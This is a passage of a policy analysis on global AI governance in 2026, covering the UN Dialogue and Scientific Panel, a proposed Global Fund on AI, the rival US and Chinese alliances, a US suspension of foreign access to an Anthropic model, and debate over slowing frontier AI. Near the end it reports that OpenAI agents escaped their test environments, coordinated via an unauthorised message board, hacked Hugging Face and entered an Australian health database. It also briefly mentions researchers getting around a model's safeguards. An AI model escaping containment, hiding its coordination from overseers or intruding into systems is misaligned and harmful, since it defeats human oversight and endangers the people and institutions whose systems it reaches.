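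The Panel also reported on dangers that the G77's statements cover much less. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling these agents lag behind. The report links chatbots' tendency to flatter users to severe mental health harms. Few developing countries have an institute that could produce this sort of assessment, so a free one from the UN is useful to them. But the Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

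### The Global Fund on AI

In July 2025, Guterres had already set out how governments might pay for capacity-building, in a report that the Global Digital Compact had requested. The report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A tier 0 country typically has unstable electricity, few experts, hardly any structured data and no national strategy it can carry out. Private investors have little reason to fund AI there because the expected returns are too low for the risk.

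Guterres therefore proposed a pooled fund that would give grants to these countries first. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of them reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country usually has a strategy, basic computing power in its universities or ministries, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming.

The United Nations counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands, and expects most of the fund's early recipients to be among them. If the fund were split evenly among all 92, each would get about $11 million to $33 million. That could pay for training, datasets and a good deal of rented cloud computing, which is roughly what the report recommends at this stage, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

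Governments and philanthropic foundations would supply most of the money, and the "innovative" options would add to it. In one, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions. The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but passengers have to pay that charge, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time. Another option copies the bonds that finance vaccination in poor countries. Donors sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges. The programme can then spend the money at once, though it still depends on donors to make the pledges.

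Progress since then has consisted mostly of announcements. After submitting the report, Guterres told governments in a speech published by the United Nations that he would soon consult them and potential funders about establishing the fund. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, the top of his range, as UN News reported in *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Geneva he said he would "shortly" submit recommendations on the fund to the General Assembly. On 19 September, Schoemaker's *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026) still called the fund "proposed". In the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, the milestone marked as completed is the submission of the report.

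In early 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali, resolved to establish an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, 20 times Guterres's target. Guterres mentions the fund in his report among several recent announcements, and warns that some of them had no clear source of funding. He adds that even if the African fund could cover all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

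No pledge or payment to either fund had come to light by late 2026.

The sums are small by the industry's standards. Guterres put his $3 billion at less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. He said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. At that rate, private investment equals the whole Global Fund in about two days and the Africa AI Fund in about six weeks. Neither fund would noticeably change the shares of computing power that the Panel reported.

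The US retreat only partly explains the missing money. It probably removed one possible donor, the one with the most influence over the companies that Guterres hoped would contribute. But governments had already declined to create the fund in 2024, and since then European governments, Japan, the Gulf states and China have been free to pledge without Washington.

Cheaper forms of help have moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated training and research centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission met the day after the Dialogue ended, and this was the closest thing to the meeting between governments and companies that the G77 had asked about. The Commission has about 44 members, among them the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia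 and Togo and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. It prioritised the 2.2 billion people still offline. They need connections before they can use AI, but this problem is older than the shortage of computing power, and ITU was already working on it.

### A chance to shape the rules?

On 23 July a group of policy specialists discussed the summer's meetings under rules that kept speakers anonymous. Tanner and colleagues summarise the conversation. More than one participant saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others thought the discussion had remained abstract, with no clear path forward.

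The optimists have a good case on the agenda. At Bletchley Park, developing countries were guests at a meeting about technology built elsewhere. In Geneva, one of their ambassadors was co-chair, one theme dealt with the AI divide, and the summary adopted their argument about capacity. None of this depended on the United States leaving, since it had consented to the resolution that set up the Dialogue. A higher-ranking American delegation might have shifted the discussion to other topics, though this is speculation.

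It is harder to find rules they shaped. Participants negotiated no text at the meeting, and the summary is not binding. Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab argue that researchers and affected communities had documented most of the harms under discussion years earlier, and that the Dialogue has no authority to turn such evidence into obligations. They want it to work towards mandatory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable red lines, with regional meetings that have the resources to set its priorities.

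They also object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good for a developing country. They argue that it hides the questions of who profits and whether AI works at all in development projects. This criticism applies to the G77 as much as to the UN, although the bloc is less naive than the criticism implies. In May it warned about surveillance and manipulation, and said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", but it has so far accepted voluntary approaches on finance, where it has less leverage.

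### One more session

The General Assembly has authorised only one more Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to co-chair it. What happens after that Dialogue may depend on the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

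The scope of that review is still open. Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the UN's university, argues for a wide one. He expects a narrow review, which would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, to be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant". A wide review would also examine arrangements made outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the US-led Pax Silica and the new China-led AI organisation. Each chooses its own members, so a country left out has no standing to object to its decisions, while at the UN that country would at least have a seat.

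Schoemaker is right about who has most to gain from a wide review, but he says less about why the members of those other bodies would agree to one. Washington has rejected UN oversight of AI in principle, and Beijing may not want the UN to assess its new organisation either. A narrow review would also be useful to the G77, because the Compact itself includes the request for ways to finance AI capacity, and governments could spend the whole review asking what happened to the money.

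A wide review would also be harder for small delegations to follow. Schoemaker recognises this and wants the UN to support governments that lack the experts to form a position or the budget to send anyone. He suggests the Global Fund as one source of help.

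## Rival offers and the argument over slowing frontier AI (June to December 2026)

The largest AI powers made developing countries their own offers at two meetings, one before the Geneva Dialogue and one after it. On 25 and 26 June 2026 the US State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains. On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

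### What Washington offered

Seven rich countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. India and the Philippines were among those that joined later. Tanner and colleagues list ten more members that joined at the June summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the European Union. This brought the total to 24, counting the earlier members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). None was African, which is surprising for a partnership meant to secure critical minerals, given how much of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo).

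The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so its members owe each other very little. At the summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories intend to encourage investment in data centres and to "expand access to AI compute", mainly through private companies. The text uses the verbs "seek", "plan", "endeavor" and "explore", and contains no sums or deadlines. Its clearest content is political, a preference for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that is hard to reconcile with the G77's doubts about purely voluntary approaches.

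On 1 July the State Department invited bids for money from what it calls the Pax Fund. It expects to sign three agreements, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, for a platform that would verify and speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service. Even if all three reached the maximum, the total would be $150 million, a twentieth of what Guterres wanted for the Global Fund on AI. Panama may well get better customs software, but the agreements would not provide any country with computing power.

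Critics in the Philippines think their country has already given more to Pax Silica than it will receive. Gabriela (2026), in *Pax Silica's Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines*, notes that the government offered 1,620 hectares of land when it signed. She argues that over 50 years of assembling and testing chips for foreign companies have brought the country low wages and little technology. Her essay is a polemic, and its employment figures cover all foreign investment, not Pax Silica. The history is still a fair warning to governments that expect a place in a supply chain to turn into an industry. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the partnership but reports similar complaints from elsewhere that it is unfocused and centred on the United States.

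Joining Pax Silica also has a diplomatic meaning. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the alliance, contrasts its "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" he associates with the Global Digital Compact, which he thinks could lead to "synchronized mediocrity". Argentina's government probably agreed, since it publicly dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact, in 2024.

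### What Beijing offered

China's organisation grew from 29 founders to 37 members within about three weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European standards project in China, lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa among the members. On paper the organisation is more formal than Pax Silica, with a Council of members that takes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. Any state can join. Developing Telecoms reported that the agreement sets no conditions about values or systems of government.

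Its priorities, which resembled those of a G77 statement, were building capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work, including the Compact. Guterres attended the signing. He told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

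The resources are modest so far. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If China shared them evenly among the G77's more than 130 members, each country would get fewer than eight places a year. Xi also announced cooperation centres with the African Union and with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

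Veronika Blablová, one of three specialists quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about the organisation's funding or projects. She saw it mostly as a way to group together what China was already doing with individual countries. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, worried more that officials trained by China might take home its preference for state control of information. Both could be right, since a poorly funded body can still train people and build contacts.

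Membership may matter less than access to the models. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. A firm in Lagos can do so even though Nigeria has not joined.

African membership is small for an organisation that Xi presented as an answer to the Global South. Ten of the 29 founders were African, as were 13 of the 37 members in August. Those 13 are less than a quarter of the continent's 54 countries, and Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria and Rwanda were not among them. But only seven African countries signed individually in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, so China's organisation attracted slightly more African countries than the summits did and many more than Pax Silica.

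### Costa Rica, El Salvador and Kazakhstan

Costa Rica had co-led the negotiations on the UN's two AI bodies, and El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Neither had to give up anything at the UN to sign a non-binding declaration in Washington. Kazakhstan went further and joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation within a month. It is the only country on both the June list of Pax Silica members and the August list of the Chinese organisation's members. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that China's organisation could become a leading international institution.

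Other governments hedged through the UN. In September, Brazil and Kenya, which had joined the Chinese organisation, and India, which had joined Pax Silica, signed a declaration supporting multilateralism and UN reform, along with the European Union, Canada and Barbados.

This is sensible for a small government. It cannot know which supplier will deliver, and being courted by both gives it some bargaining power. But such loose arrangements also allow Washington and Beijing to deliver very little.

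### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Two weeks before the Pax Silica summit, Washington showed how quickly it could withdraw foreign access to American AI models. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defending their software. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern.

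Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also added a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department cited as its legal basis a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners.

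The hold was short and the model was three days old, so few hospitals or ministries can have depended on it. But governments worried about the precedent. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) describes the hold as the first use of what some had called a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. Most of the politicians she quotes are European, but the problem is worse for countries with less money to build an alternative.

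India, which had joined Pax Silica in February, and the United Kingdom, a founder, both lost access despite their partnership with Washington. The June summit took place during the hold, so 35 governments endorsed wider access to AI while one of the most capable American models was unavailable to their citizens. When the US government began to relax its position on 26 June, selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

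In India, commentators proposed a public AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion, and greater use of open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the AI company Sarvam, warned against confusing access with ownership, as Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026) reported. Sarvam sells a domestic alternative, so the warning also served its commercial interests. The proposed fund would spend more in a year than Guterres wanted for the poorest 92 countries together, and most of those countries have no company comparable to Sarvam.

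The hold also undercut the American offer. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that Washington cannot easily export its full range of AI technology while refusing foreigners the best models. He counts some 46 countries that were already publicly funding sovereign AI projects. Blablová thought the episode made China look like the steadier partner. That is true of models a country has already downloaded, because nobody can switch them off, but it is uncertain whether Chinese companies will keep publishing new ones.

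### 128 speeches in September

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count includes rich countries and doesn't show what any of them wanted. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes enough of the speeches to show how far developing countries differed.

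Several governments wanted a part in writing the rules for AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, claimed a stake in them for Africa. Lamola and DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, both connected AI to the minerals their countries mine. The G77, to which both countries belong, had left minerals out of its Geneva statement. Suminwa also supported the UN's proposed fund for capacity-building. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, focused on technology transfer, skills and affordable access.

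Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was impatient with talk of danger. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. He accepted that AI could serve war but wanted it used for health care, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulation because, he argued, it lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities, a position compatible with either accepting or refusing international safety rules.

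On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI before the Council a year earlier, now said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China wanted shared governance. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

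Pakistan took the most careful position on slowing down. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar had signed the agreement on China's organisation in July. He endorsed it again in New York and warned of cyberattacks, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

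### Would slowing down lock in the leaders?

The argument behind Dar's sentence is roughly that a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, have the frontier models and the computing power to improve them. If governments slowed development now, these companies would keep their models and go on selling them, while a newcomer would have to pass tests and obtain licences that the leaders never needed at the same stage. The officials who decide when it is safe to speed up again would probably come from the same few countries. Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, made a milder version of the argument at the Shanghai conference, saying that governance should not mean "regulating at the very beginning", before a country has had the chance to take part in the AI economy (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

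The strength of this argument depends on what governments slow down. A limit on training models more capable than today's best would mainly bind the leaders, giving everyone else time to catch up. It would delay the benefits Nigeria wants but narrow the gap. Limits on release and export have the opposite effect, because the developers and their own government can keep using the strongest models while other countries wait. This is close to what happened with Mythos 5 in June. Dar's worry therefore applies much more to controls on access than to a slowdown in training, and a treaty could include one without the other.

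The main objection is that the dangers cross borders. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers worldwide download open models. The UN's Scientific Panel described the incident just as the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Security Council meeting, the prime minister of Australia, which has no frontier developer, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, told the Council that this was a danger "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

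A poor country with few security specialists would probably cope worse with such an intrusion than Australia. Governments in the Global South therefore have their own reasons to want controls on frontier developers, and "paranoia" seems the wrong word for a risk that had already led to two known incidents. If anything, the objection supports Mottley, because a state that bears a risk has a claim to a say in how others manage it. The objection does not show that the leaders should decide on the controls alone.

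The obvious bargain seems to be that developing countries would accept slower frontier development in return for guaranteed access to existing models. Guterres had called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for them. A reliable guarantee would address much of the complaint about gatekeeping, though not the part about who makes the rules.

Wider access would offer less protection against accidents. A health ministry with full access to a model is just as exposed as one without it to an agent that escapes from someone else's laboratory. Access to models like Mythos 5 would help the ministry find the vulnerabilities in its systems first, but only if it had staff to fix them, so the old request for capacity is relevant again. Wider access to the strongest models without safeguards would also help attackers.

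It is also unclear who could give the guarantee. Washington withdrew Fable 5 in an afternoon, and a promise that a national-security order can override offers little assurance. Open models avoid this problem because nobody can withdraw them after release, but that also makes it impossible to recall a dangerous one. A bargain that also covered accidents would have to add help with cyber defence and a right to prompt notice of incidents.

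### Twenty-two leaders and a deal between two countries

Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. It asks for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a look at whether the world needs an international institution for this. These controls fall mostly on developers, so they would place little direct burden on countries without frontier developers. The dispute would more likely be about who runs the institution.

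The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. Jahangir and Hendrix do not name them, so it is unclear from their account which ones lead developing countries. Even if all 22 came from the Global South, they would represent about a sixth of the G77. Pakistan is sympathetic to pacing, but that does not mean it endorsed this text.

The United States and China had meanwhile reached their own deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow. Other countries could benefit indirectly, since a crisis between the two would hurt everyone. If one side's agent damages the other's networks, a warning might keep the two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a bilateral deal does not by itself give Kenya or Bangladesh a right to a warning when an agent enters their systems, or any influence over what counts as an incident.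 The two countries with most of the computing power can make such arrangements without the UN, whatever Washington says about global governance. The Center suggests that the various efforts might eventually meet in the UN's processes.

The United Kingdom wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global AI principles. Most developing countries are not G20 members, although the African Union is. Barbados was due to host the Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting in November.

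That month Pakistan returned to the Security Council to ask for limits on military AI, which is outside the remit of both new UN bodies. Its envoy said current wars were becoming "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting" and that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Guterres agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions.
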